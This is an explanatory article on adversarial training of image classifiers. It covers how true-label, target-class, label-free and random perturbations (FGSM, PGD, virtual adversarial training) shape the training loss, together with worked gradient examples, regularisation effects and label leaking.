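# Targeted, untargeted and random perturbations in adversarial training

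## Adversarial training and the four sources of a perturbation

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model on inputs that an algorithm has altered slightly so that the model gets them wrong. The algorithm computes new alterations, called perturbations, throughout training, always against the model in its current state, and the model learns to give the right answer despite them. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers and use it to make models harder to deceive and to lower their error on ordinary data. A perturbation can come from four sources. An algorithm can compute it from the correct label, from a wrong label chosen beforehand or from the model's own prediction, or can draw it at random.

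### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes a list of numbers $x$, one for each colour value of each pixel, and returns a score for each of $k$ classes. These scores, $z_1, \dots, z_k$, are its logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities,

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}},$$

and the classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability. Training also needs a measure of how bad an answer is. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss, $L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_y$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y$ for the correct class. Suppose three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

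Ordinary training lowers the average loss by following its gradient with respect to the weights. The loss also has a gradient with respect to the input, which gives how fast the loss changes as each pixel changes. Anyone who can compute that gradient can use it to look for a damaging change to the image.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that a very small change to an image can make a network misclassify it. They took an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, and searched for the perturbation $r$ of smallest Euclidean length for which the network classified $x + r$ as $l$. They found one for every sample they tried, usually too faint to see, and called the resulting images adversarial examples. The network AlexNet classified several perturbed photographs as "ostrich" after recognising the originals correctly. The amount of distortion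 could not explain these errors. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%, while random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 reduced it only to 51%, even though it made the digits hardly readable.

Most later work instead limits the size of the change and looks for the perturbation that does the most damage within that limit. The limit is called the perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, and is measured in a stated norm. Under the $L_\infty$ norm, the size of a perturbation is its largest change to any single input value, so every pixel may change by up to $\varepsilon$ at once. Under the $L_2$ norm, it is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so a big change to a few pixels leaves less of the budget for the others.

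The same $\varepsilon$ allows perturbations of different sizes in the $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ norms. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, uses the public leaderboard RobustBench, which tests models on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) in separate tracks with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and an $L_2$ budget of 0.5. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and changing each by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an $L_2$ length of about 1.74, more than three times the $L_2$ budget. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, say that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly, but they still use the common ones.

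### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard formulation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right].$$

The inner maximisation searches, within the budget, for the perturbation $\delta$ that most raises the loss on one example. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce this worst loss, averaged over the data. If the inner maximum for an image is small enough, no perturbation within the budget changes the network's answer. That would be a guarantee against every attack of the stated size, known or unknown. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so in practice the guarantee depends on how close the search comes to it.

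The cheapest search is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For small $\delta$ the loss is roughly $L(\theta, x, y) + g \cdot \delta$. An $L_\infty$ budget limits each coordinate separately, so the best choice is $+\varepsilon$ wherever $g$ is positive and $-\varepsilon$ wherever it is negative:

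$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

Under an $L_2$ budget, the same argument gives $\delta = \varepsilon g / \|g\|_2$, a step of length $\varepsilon$ along the gradient. The derivation also suggests why invisible changes can do so much harm. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the sign step changes the output by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the true worst case. One such model, trained to distinguish 3s from 7s, had an error rate of 1.6%, which FGSM raised to 99% with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on pixels scaled from 0 to 1.

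Deep networks are only approximately linear, and over a long step the approximation can fail. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon \left( x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right) \right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the projection, which moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. For $L_\infty$, it clips each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attack using only gradients would not do much better than PGD. Their evidence is experimental, and they allowed that gradient methods might miss isolated points with higher loss.

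One training step on CIFAR-10, with their settings, goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of images with their correct labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget, here 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale.
3. Hold the weights fixed and take seven PGD steps of size 2 on each image.
4. Compute the loss on the perturbed images against the original, correct labels, and update the weights to lower it.

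The update changes the model, so the next batch needs new perturbations. Each PGD step requires a forward and backward pass through the network, so the procedure takes around eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

The last step is not obviously valid, because the update ignores how the worst perturbation shifts when the weights change. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, shows that for smooth functions the gradient computed at an exact inner maximiser gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds in practice, since the activation functions of real networks have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maximisers. The training loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily.

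Some recipes train on unaltered images as well as adversarial ones. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the clean and adversarial losses equal weight. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, replaced 16 images in each batch of 32 with adversarial versions and gave those a weight of 0.3 relative to the clean ones.

The results of adversarial training are reported as clean accuracy, measured on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy, measured under a stated attack. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues used reached 95.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with normal training. After adversarial training, its clean accuracy was 87.3%, and its robust accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM and 45.8% against PGD with 20 steps. A claim of robustness has to name the attack because accuracy can differ greatly between attacks. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on one-step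 perturbations of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It scored 74.5% against a one-step attack with a budget of 8, but 3.0% against an iterated version of the same attack.

### Where the perturbation comes from

Adversarial training usually chooses the perturbation by running PGD on the correct label, but the same training loop can use another search or no search at all.

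| Source | What it needs to know | What it tries to achieve | Typical form |
|---|---|---|---|
| True label | The correct class and the model's gradient | Raise the loss on the correct class, with any wrong answer counting as success | $+\varepsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$ |
| Chosen wrong class $t$ | The class to aim at and the model's gradient | Lower the loss on $t$, so that the model predicts $t$ | $-\varepsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t))$ |
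| The model's own prediction | The model's current output and its gradient | Move the output as far as possible from what it was, right or wrong | $\delta$ that maximises $D[p(x), p(x+\delta)]$ |
| Chance | Only the budget and a distribution to draw from | Nothing in particular; it samples the neighbourhood of the input | $\delta$ drawn uniformly from $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$ for each pixel |

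In the third row, $p(x)$ is the full set of predicted probabilities and $D$ measures how far apart two such sets are. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) introduced this label-free perturbation, which suits unlabelled data, in *Virtual Adversarial Training*. A simpler label-free method treats the model's most likely class as the correct one. Kurakin and colleagues recommended this for testing robustness, because a one-step perturbation built from the true label can reveal that label to the model, an effect known as label leaking.

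The rows of the table overlap in some ways. One popular target is the wrong class to which the model currently assigns the lowest probability. That choice depends on the model's prediction, even though the perturbation then aims at a fixed class. PGD with a random start combines chance with a gradient search. The rows differ in the quantity that the search raises or lowers, except for the last row, which involves no search.

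### What "targeted" and "untargeted" mean

The usual names for the first two rows are often misleading at first. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls an attack targeted if the attacker chooses the class that the model should output, and untargeted if any incorrect class will do. These names describe the result the attacker wants, not the information used to compute the perturbation.

Despite its name, an untargeted perturbation requires the true label, which a targeted one can do without. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026), an untargeted attack maximises the loss on the true label. A targeted attack minimises the loss on a target label and uses the true label only to ensure that the two differ. Kurakin and colleagues skipped even this check. They targeted either a random class or the least likely one, because neither is likely to be correct. With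 1,000 classes, a random pick has a one in a thousand chance of being the true class.

*Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which deals with models for networked data such as social networks, uses "targeted" more loosely. It sorts perturbations by whether computing them uses label information, calling adversarial perturbations "targeted" and random noise "non-targeted". Ordinary PGD against the true label would then count as targeted, although it is untargeted under NIST's definition. A perturbation computed from the model's own prediction has no clear place in this scheme, because it is adversarial but uses no labels. Since usage varies, it is safer to check the loss function than to rely on the word "targeted" in a paper on adversarial training.

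*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) uses better names, calling attacks that push away from the correct class "label-indiscriminate" and attacks that push towards a specific class "label-targeted". The survey also points out that the distinction disappears when there are only two classes, such as malicious and benign software. The two probabilities sum to one, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount. With more classes, the two kinds of search differ but remain related. According to Carlini and Wagner, an untargeted attack takes less computation than running a targeted attack for every wrong class and keeping the closest result, but is often less accurate. On ImageNet, targeting every wrong class would take 999 searches for each image.

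"True-label perturbation" and "target-class perturbation" are unambiguous, and so are "label-free" and "random" for the other two.

### Resisting an attacker and regularising

Adversarial training began with two separate aims, and early experiments achieved both. One was robustness, meaning correct answers under attack. The other was regularisation, which involves no attacker and which Miyato and colleagues describe as managing the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. In the MNIST experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training cut the test error on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network overfitted slightly without adversarial training, with an error of 1.14%, but averaged 0.78% with it. Error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

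On the larger ImageNet dataset, Kurakin and colleagues found that adversarial training greatly improved accuracy against one-step attacks but reduced accuracy on clean images by 0.8 percentage points. A possible explanation, they suggested, is that a regulariser helps when a model has memorised a small training set. ImageNet models of the time still made many errors on their own training data, so regularising them further could do more harm than good. They recommended adversarial training when a model overfits or when security matters.

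Random noise can regularise a network without protecting it from adversarial examples. It has long been used as a regulariser, and Miyato and colleagues cite an early proof by Bishop that adding Gaussian noise to the inputs amounts to adding a penalty that smooths the model's output. But it gave almost no protection in control experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues. Networks trained with noise of the same maximum size as the FGSM perturbations still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of FGSM examples, depending on the type of noise, compared with 89.4% without noise.

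Adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy, but by less than it did in 2017. Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with normally trained baselines of the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained models lost an average of 3.5 points of clean accuracy under the $L_2$ budget and 7.6 points under the $L_\infty$ budget. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, they lost an average of 17.5 points. About half of the baselines came from a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With only exact matches, the CIFAR-100 loss falls to 14.0 points. Only two models beat their baselines, each by less than half a point. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the $L_\infty$ budget had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks. The best normally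 trained model reached 99.5% on clean images.

Under the min-max objective, robustness depends on the worst perturbation within the budget. Zhang and colleagues instead work with probabilistic robustness, the chance that a perturbation drawn from a given distribution leaves the model's answer correct. A model can do very well by that measure and still have a few directions in which a tiny step changes its answer, and gradient search is good at finding them.

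## What the label changes in the gradient and in the training loss

A gradient search finds damaging directions by differentiating a loss with respect to the input. The label appears only once in that derivative, so the effect of replacing or removing it can be found with a short calculation.

### The input gradient of cross-entropy

In terms of the logits, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L(\theta, x, y) = \log \sum_i e^{z_i} - z_y .$$

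Oberman (2019), in *Partial Differential Equation Regularization for Supervised Machine Learning*, reads this as a smoothed version of the gap between the highest logit and the correct one. The derivative of the first term with respect to $z_j$ is the probability $p_j$. The second term contributes $-1$ when $j = y$ and nothing otherwise. Write $e_y$ for the one-hot label, a vector with 1 in position $y$ and 0 elsewhere, and $J$ for the Jacobian of the logits, the matrix whose $j$-th row is the gradient of $z_j$ with respect to the input. The chain rule then gives

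$$\nabla_x L = J^\top (p - e_y) = \sum_{j \ne y} p_j \left( \nabla z_j - \nabla z_y \right).$$

Each bracket in the sum is the direction that most raises one wrong class's score relative to the correct class's. The true-label perturbation follows a mixture of these directions, weighted by the current probabilities, so it mainly raises the scores of wrong classes that already have relatively high probabilities.

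As a worked example, suppose a model has two inputs, three classes and logits $z = Wx$, where the rows of $W$ are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, so that $J = W$ everywhere. At the input $x = (1, 0.5)$, the logits are 1, 0.5 and −1.5, and the probabilities are 0.592, 0.359 and 0.049. The perturbation can change each coordinate by up to $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

Suppose class 1 is correct. The loss is 0.524 and its input gradient is $(-0.456, 0.311)$. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so it moves the input by $(-0.25, +0.25)$ to $(0.75, 0.75)$, where the loss is 0.745. Classes 1 and 2 have equal logits there, so the full-budget step ends on the decision boundary between them.

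### Putting another class in the label's place

A target-class perturbation steps down the gradient $J^\top(p - e_t)$ for the chosen class $t$, instead of up. With the runner-up, class 2, as the target, the gradient is $(0.544, -0.689)$ and the step is $(-0.25, +0.25)$, the same as the step away from the correct class.

Targeting class 3, the least likely class, gives a different step. The gradient is $(1.544, 1.311)$, the input moves to $(0.75, 0.25)$, and the loss on class 1 rises only to 0.577. The step doubles the probability of class 3, from 0.049 to 0.098, but it also lowers the logit of class 2, the only class close enough to overtake class 1.

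The two gradients also differ in size. When a model is confident and correct, $p$ is close to $e_y$ and the true-label gradient is close to zero, while the gradient for a wrong target stays large. FGSM discards this difference because it uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate.

The predicted class can also replace the true label, and Kurakin and colleagues recommended it for one-step tests. The substitution matters only for inputs that the model misclassifies, because otherwise the two labels are the same.

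The budget in this example allows four sign patterns. The table gives the loss for each pattern under two assumptions about the correct class. The last column gives the KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities have moved from their original values.

| Change to the input | Steps that produce it | Loss if class 1 is correct | Loss if class 2 is correct | KL divergence from the original prediction |
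|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.524 | 1.024 | 0 |
| $(-, +)$ | Away from class 1; towards class 2 | 0.745 | 0.745 | 0.029 |
| $(-, -)$ | Towards class 3 | 0.577 | 1.077 | 0.016 |
| $(+, +)$ | Away from class 3 | 0.498 | 0.998 | 0.010 |
| $(+, -)$ | Away from class 2; towards class 1 | 0.359 | 1.359 | 0.027 |

If class 1 is correct, a sign pattern drawn at random gives an average loss of 0.545, barely above the clean loss. Two of the four patterns lower the loss.

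### Putting the prediction itself in the label's place

A label-free search takes the model's full set of probabilities as its reference, including the smaller ones. It maximises the KL divergence

$$D(r) = \sum_i p_i(x) \log \frac{p_i(x)}{p_i(x + r)},$$

where $r$ is the perturbation. Up to a constant, this is a cross-entropy loss with the vector $p(x)$ in place of the one-hot label, so its gradient has the same form as before:

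$$\nabla_r D(r) = J(x + r)^\top \left( p(x + r) - p(x) \right).$$

At $r = 0$ the bracket is zero, so the gradient is zero too. Miyato and colleagues reach the same conclusion by noting that the divergence has its minimum there. A one-step method that starts from the clean input therefore has no gradient to follow. Virtual adversarial training instead starts from a small random displacement and uses power iteration, which finds a matrix's dominant direction.

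The matrix in question comes from differentiating once more. The term containing the derivative of $J$ multiplies a bracket equal to zero, so it disappears and leaves

$$D(r) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} r^\top H r, \qquad H = J^\top \left( \mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^\top \right) J .$$

$H$ is the Fisher information of the prediction with respect to the input. *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (2018) identified $H$ with the Hessian of the divergence. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that it is also the covariance of the logit gradients over classes drawn from the model's own probabilities. A perturbation that raises every logit by the same amount doesn't change $D$, while one that spreads the logits of the likely classes apart changes it a lot.

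Under an $L_2$ budget, the best $r$ to this order lies along the eigenvector of $H$ with the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1$. But $r$ and $-r$ give the same value of $r^\top H r$, so the calculation picks out an axis and leaves the direction along it open. In the three-class example,

$$H \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.345 & -0.120 \\ -0.120 & 0.311 \end{pmatrix},$$

with $\lambda_1 \approx 0.450$ and an eigenvector of about $(-0.755, 0.656)$. That is within 7 degrees of the true-label gradient when class 1 is correct. One end of the axis leads towards the boundary with class 2, and the other leads deeper into class 1. The table's $(-, +)$ and $(+, -)$ rows lie near these two ends, and their divergences of 0.029 and 0.027 are almost equal. Their losses on class 1 are 0.745 and 0.359.

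With two classes, small $L_2$ steps with and without the label lie on exactly the same line, and the label determines only the sign. Let $m = z_1 - z_2$. The true-label gradient is $-(1 - p_1)\nabla m$ if class 1 is correct and $+(1 - p_2)\nabla m$ if class 2 is. The matrix becomes $H = p_1 p_2 \, \nabla m \, \nabla m^\top$, whose only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue points along $\nabla m$. With more classes, the label also affects the line, because it determines which logit differences enter the gradient.

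Wei and colleagues tested both ideas in training, on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network. One of their methods searches for the perturbation that maximises the sum of the cross-entropy and the divergence. The divergence has almost no gradient near the clean input, so the first step is close to an ordinary true-label step and the divergence matters only afterwards. The resulting network had 70.15% robust accuracy against AutoAttack under an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, compared with 62.37% for training on cross-entropy perturbations and 64.93% for training on divergence perturbations. But the divergence run used TRADES, an earlier method that also puts the divergence into the training loss, so the runs differed in more than the search, and the 70.15% is weak evidence about the choice of perturbation.

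Their other method steps along the sign of the main eigenvector of $H$. The published algorithm has no rule for choosing between the eigenvector and its negative, so some of its perturbations may well make a training image easier to classify. The network still scored 70.47% on the same test, but that score is hard to interpret because the perturbations were allowed to be much larger in training (up to 8/255 per pixel) than in the test.

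### Training on examples the model gets wrong

The choice between the true and predicted label matters most for a misclassified input. Suppose that class 2 is correct in the three-class example, but the model predicts class 1. The true-label step is now $(+0.25, -0.25)$. It raises the loss from 1.02 to 1.36 and widens the gap between the two leading logits from 0.5 to 1. FGSM on the predicted class moves the input in the opposite direction, away from the wrong prediction, which lowers the loss to 0.74.

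Both procedures then train on the correct label, class 2. The true-label step increases the error that the weight update has to correct, while the predicted-label step makes the image easier to classify correctly by moving it to or near the boundary.

In *A3T*, Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2022) argue that computing perturbations from the true label causes overfitting. These perturbations move misclassified examples away from the decision boundary and further into another class's region, and a large network can then bend its boundary sharply to fit them. Their method computes every perturbation from the predicted label but still trains on the true label. They prove that, for a linear classifier, this puts perturbed versions of misclassified points at least as close to the boundary as the standard method does. On a synthetic problem with two crescent-shaped classes of 16 training points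 each, their method raised test accuracy by 1.2 points, to 83.6%.

On CIFAR-10, their network had 88.98% clean accuracy and 54.59% robust accuracy against 20-step PGD, compared with 87.30% and 52.68% for standard adversarial training. The gain may be smaller than it looks, because the clean and FGSM accuracies they list for standard training match those Mądry and colleagues published in 2017, which suggests that the baseline was not trained with the same recipe as their network.

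They also fine-tuned a language model on several text tasks, perturbing its internal representations of words. Across the six tasks scored by accuracy, switching from true to predicted labels raised average clean accuracy from 84.4% to 88.4%, but one task, MRPC, accounted for about four fifths of the gain. Robust accuracy improved on three tasks and fell on the other three.

An earlier experiment shows that misclassified examples need some perturbation. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with PGD, then set aside the 13% of training images it got wrong and an equal number it got right. They retrained the network several times, treating one of the two groups differently each time. Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed drastically reduced robustness, while leaving the correctly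 classified ones unperturbed had only a slight effect. Replacing PGD with FGSM on the misclassified images made hardly any difference.

Wang and colleagues did not try perturbations that lower the loss, so their result does not contradict the argument for predicted labels. It does suggest that using predicted labels reduces robustness, since hard examples evidently contribute a lot to it. Altinisik and colleagues' comparison with MART, the method that Wang and colleagues built on their findings, also suggests that predicted labels favour clean accuracy but somewhat reduce robustness. MART keeps true-label perturbations and adds a divergence penalty that weighs most heavily on examples with a low probability for the correct class. With the same cross-entropy loss, MART had lower clean accuracy than the predicted-label method (84.24% against 88.98%), but its best robust accuracy against PGD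 was higher (56.27% against 54.59%).

### What training minimises when the budget is small

When the logits are linear in the input, as in the three-class example, the loss after any perturbation $\delta$ splits exactly into three parts:

$$L(x + \delta, y) = L(x, y) + g_y \cdot \delta + D(\delta), \qquad g_y = J^\top (p - e_y).$$

The label affects the change in loss only through the middle term, which reverses sign when $\delta$ does. The last term is the divergence from the original prediction, which is the same for every label and never negative. For the FGSM step on class 1, the three terms are 0.524, 0.192 and 0.029, which add up to 0.745. The middle term averages zero over the four sign patterns, so a random perturbation adds only the divergence on average, about 0.021. Deep networks have an extra term for the curvature of the logits, but many are piecewise linear, and for those the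 identity holds within each piece.

As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the middle term falls in proportion to $\varepsilon$ and the divergence in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. A true-label search therefore maximises $g_y \cdot \delta$ to a first approximation. The largest value of $g_y \cdot \delta$ over perturbations of norm 1 is, by definition, the dual norm of $g_y$, written $\lVert g_y \rVert_*$. This gives

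$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta, y) = L(x, y) + \varepsilon \lVert g_y \rVert_* + o(\varepsilon),$$

where $o(\varepsilon)$ stands for terms that shrink faster than $\varepsilon$. The dual of $L_\infty$ is the $L_1$ norm, the sum of absolute values, and $L_2$ is its own dual. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived this penalty from the min-max problem, and *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under $\ell_\infty$-Perturbation* (2024) states it with the remainder term. If training averages the clean and adversarial losses, as Goodfellow and colleagues did, the weight on the penalty is $\varepsilon/2$.

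The other searches lead to different training losses. In the table, $L_y$ is the clean loss on the correct class and $g_c$ is the gradient with class $c$ as the label.

| Perturbation | Training loss for small $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|
| True label | $L_y + \varepsilon \lVert g_y \rVert_*$ |
| Target class $t$, sign step | $L_y - \varepsilon \, g_y \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_t)$ |
| Predicted class $\hat{y}$, sign step | $L_y + \varepsilon \, g_y \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{\hat{y}})$ |
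| Label-free, $L_2$ | $L_y + \tfrac{1}{2} \alpha \varepsilon^2 \lambda_1$ |

Only the first and last rows are guaranteed to add to the clean loss. A target-class step can lower the loss on the correct class if the two classes depend on the input in similar ways. For example, if the model misclassifies an image of one dog breed as a wolf, a step towards another breed may raise the probability of both breeds. Under an $L_\infty$ budget, the third row matches the first whenever the prediction is correct.

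The last row comes from Miyato and colleagues, who add the divergence to the clean loss with a weight $\alpha$. The maximum divergence over perturbations of length $\varepsilon$ is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\lambda_1$, whereas random perturbations of the same length penalise the sum of the eigenvalues. When $\varepsilon$ is small, $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon^2$ appear only as a product, so tuning one of them is enough. Miyato and colleagues fixed $\alpha$ at 1 in their benchmark experiments and tuned only $\varepsilon$.

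At the same small budget, the label-free penalty is much weaker than the true-label penalty. In the three-class example with an $L_2$ budget of 0.25, the label-free penalty is 0.014 (with $\alpha = 1$) and the true-label penalty is 0.138. Halving the budget would divide the label-free penalty by four and the true-label penalty by two.

The penalties also weight examples differently. With two classes, the true-label penalty is proportional to $1 - p_y$, and the label-free penalty to $p_1 p_2$. For an input that the model classifies correctly with 99% confidence, both factors are about 0.01. If the model is 99% confident in the wrong class, the first factor rises to 0.99 while the second stays at about 0.01. True-label training therefore penalizes confident errors most heavily, while label-free training relies mostly on the clean loss to correct them.

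Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) tested these approximations in real networks in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, some with an explicit gradient penalty and others on adversarial examples. At matching strengths, the two methods gave nearly identical gradient norms, accuracy and vulnerability. Training with PGD gave a similar trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. However, their test attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255. The penalty also worked less well outside the training set. During training, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images.

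A first-order penalty has limits that show at larger budgets. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) argues that neither penalising the input gradient nor training on one-step perturbations protects sufficiently against iterative attacks. The ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues trained on one-step perturbations is an extreme case of one-step training failing in this way. By contrast, Oberman reports that a squared gradient penalty, approximated by finite differences, gave robustness comparable to many steps of adversarial training with the computation of one step. The small-$\varepsilon$ formulas are still a good guide to what each label choice encourages, but they cannot establish how robust a trained network will be to PGD at 8/255.

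### The exact case: logistic regression

For logistic regression no approximation is necessary. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the model give class $+1$ the probability $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$. The loss is

$$\zeta\left(-y(w \cdot x + b)\right), \qquad \zeta(u) = \log(1 + e^u).$$

The quantity $M = y(w \cdot x + b)$ is the margin, which is positive when the prediction is correct. The loss depends on nothing else and falls as the margin grows, so the worst perturbation is the one that reduces the margin most. A perturbation $\delta$ changes it by $y \, w \cdot \delta$. Under an $L_\infty$ budget, the minimum is $-\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$, reached at $\delta = -\varepsilon y \, \mathrm{sign}(w)$. That is the FGSM step, and the worst-case loss is

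$$\zeta\left(\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 - y(w \cdot x + b)\right)$$

for a budget of any size. Goodfellow and colleagues derived this result, although the formula as printed in their paper also multiplies the norm by $y$, which is correct only for the positive class.

The expression resembles $L_1$ weight decay, a standard regulariser that adds a multiple of $\lVert w \rVert_1$ to the loss, but adversarial training puts the norm inside $\zeta$, where it reduces the margin. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) gives upper and lower bounds for linear classifiers that show the same kind of penalty, with the dual norm of $w$ in place of the $L_1$ norm.

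Because $\zeta$ is nearly flat for large negative arguments, the penalty shrinks toward zero as the margin grows. When $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 = 1$, the perturbation adds 0.92 to the loss of an example with a margin of −2, 0.38 at a margin of 1, and 0.004 at a margin of 6. Weight decay with coefficient $\varepsilon$ would add 1 in every case.

Scaling up the weights does not by itself avoid the penalty, since it multiplies the margin and $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$ by the same factor. Scaling lowers an example's worst-case loss only if the margin already exceeds $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$, meaning the example lies on the correct side of the decision boundary and more than $\varepsilon$ from it. When a model is too simple to classify most examples correctly by that distance, the penalty stays active, and Goodfellow and colleagues warn that adversarial training then worsens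 underfitting.

With more than two classes, weight decay overstates the threat further. It penalises each class's weights as though an attacker could perturb every logit independently, but the same $\delta$ affects all the logits and usually cannot align with every class's weights at once. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the effect of this on MNIST. Adversarial training worked well with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, while $L_1$ weight decay on the first layer with a coefficient of 0.0025 left the network stuck at more than 5% error on its training set. Smaller coefficients let the network train but had no regularising benefit.

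## Label leaking: when the perturbation reveals the answer

Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on FGSM perturbations computed from the true label. The network then classified FGSM-perturbed photographs more accurately than the originals, although the perturbations are meant to make images harder to classify. The researchers called this effect label leaking.

### How a single step carries the label

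The signs of an FGSM perturbation depend on the label. In the three-class example, the steps away from classes 1, 2 and 3 are $(-, +)$, $(+, -)$ and $(+, +)$. These patterns stay the same at every input where class 3 has the lowest probability, so anyone could identify the label from the perturbation alone.

A network receives only the sum of the image and the perturbation. Detecting the perturbation's pattern in that sum is easier than its faintness suggests, because the evidence adds up over pixels. Suppose that FGSM gives every image of class $y$ the same sign pattern $s_y$, and that a filter computes $s_y \cdot (x + \delta)$. With $n$ pixel values, the perturbation contributes $\varepsilon n$. If the signs are unrelated to the image, the image contributes a random amount of typical size $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the pixel values. For CIFAR-10, with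 $n = 3072$, $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and $\sigma$ around 0.25, the perturbation contributes about 96 and the image about 14. If the perturbation matches its class's pattern on only 60% of the pixel values, it still contributes about 19. This is a rough estimate, since real perturbations vary and convolutional filters are small.

Networks do learn such patterns when they can. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, one pattern per class, changing each pixel by 8/255. A normally trained network was almost perfect on test images that had the patterns and no better than guessing on images without them. When the researchers gave test images the pattern of a different class, accuracy fell to nearly zero, because the network was classifying images by the pattern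 instead of the photograph.

### The ImageNet experiment

Kurakin and colleagues trained the image classifier Inception v3 for 150,000 steps on FGSM perturbations, and trained a second copy on single-step perturbations towards the least likely class. They tested each network on the kind of perturbation it had trained on. Perturbation budgets are on the 0–255 pixel scale.

| Perturbation in training and testing | Clean | $\varepsilon = 2$ | $\varepsilon = 4$ | $\varepsilon = 8$ | $\varepsilon = 16$ |
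|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (true label) | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

At $\varepsilon = 8$, the attack raised the first network's accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. The network had misclassified 23.4% of the clean images, so the attack must have corrected at least half of those errors.

Their formal definition applies to single examples. Let $x_{\text{with}}$ be an adversarial image computed using the true label $y$, and $x_{\text{without}}$ the corresponding image computed without it. The label has leaked if and only if the model classifies $x_{\text{with}}$ as $y$ and misclassifies $x_{\text{without}}$. The definition doesn't involve clean accuracy, which becomes relevant only when so many labels leak that adversarial accuracy exceeds it.

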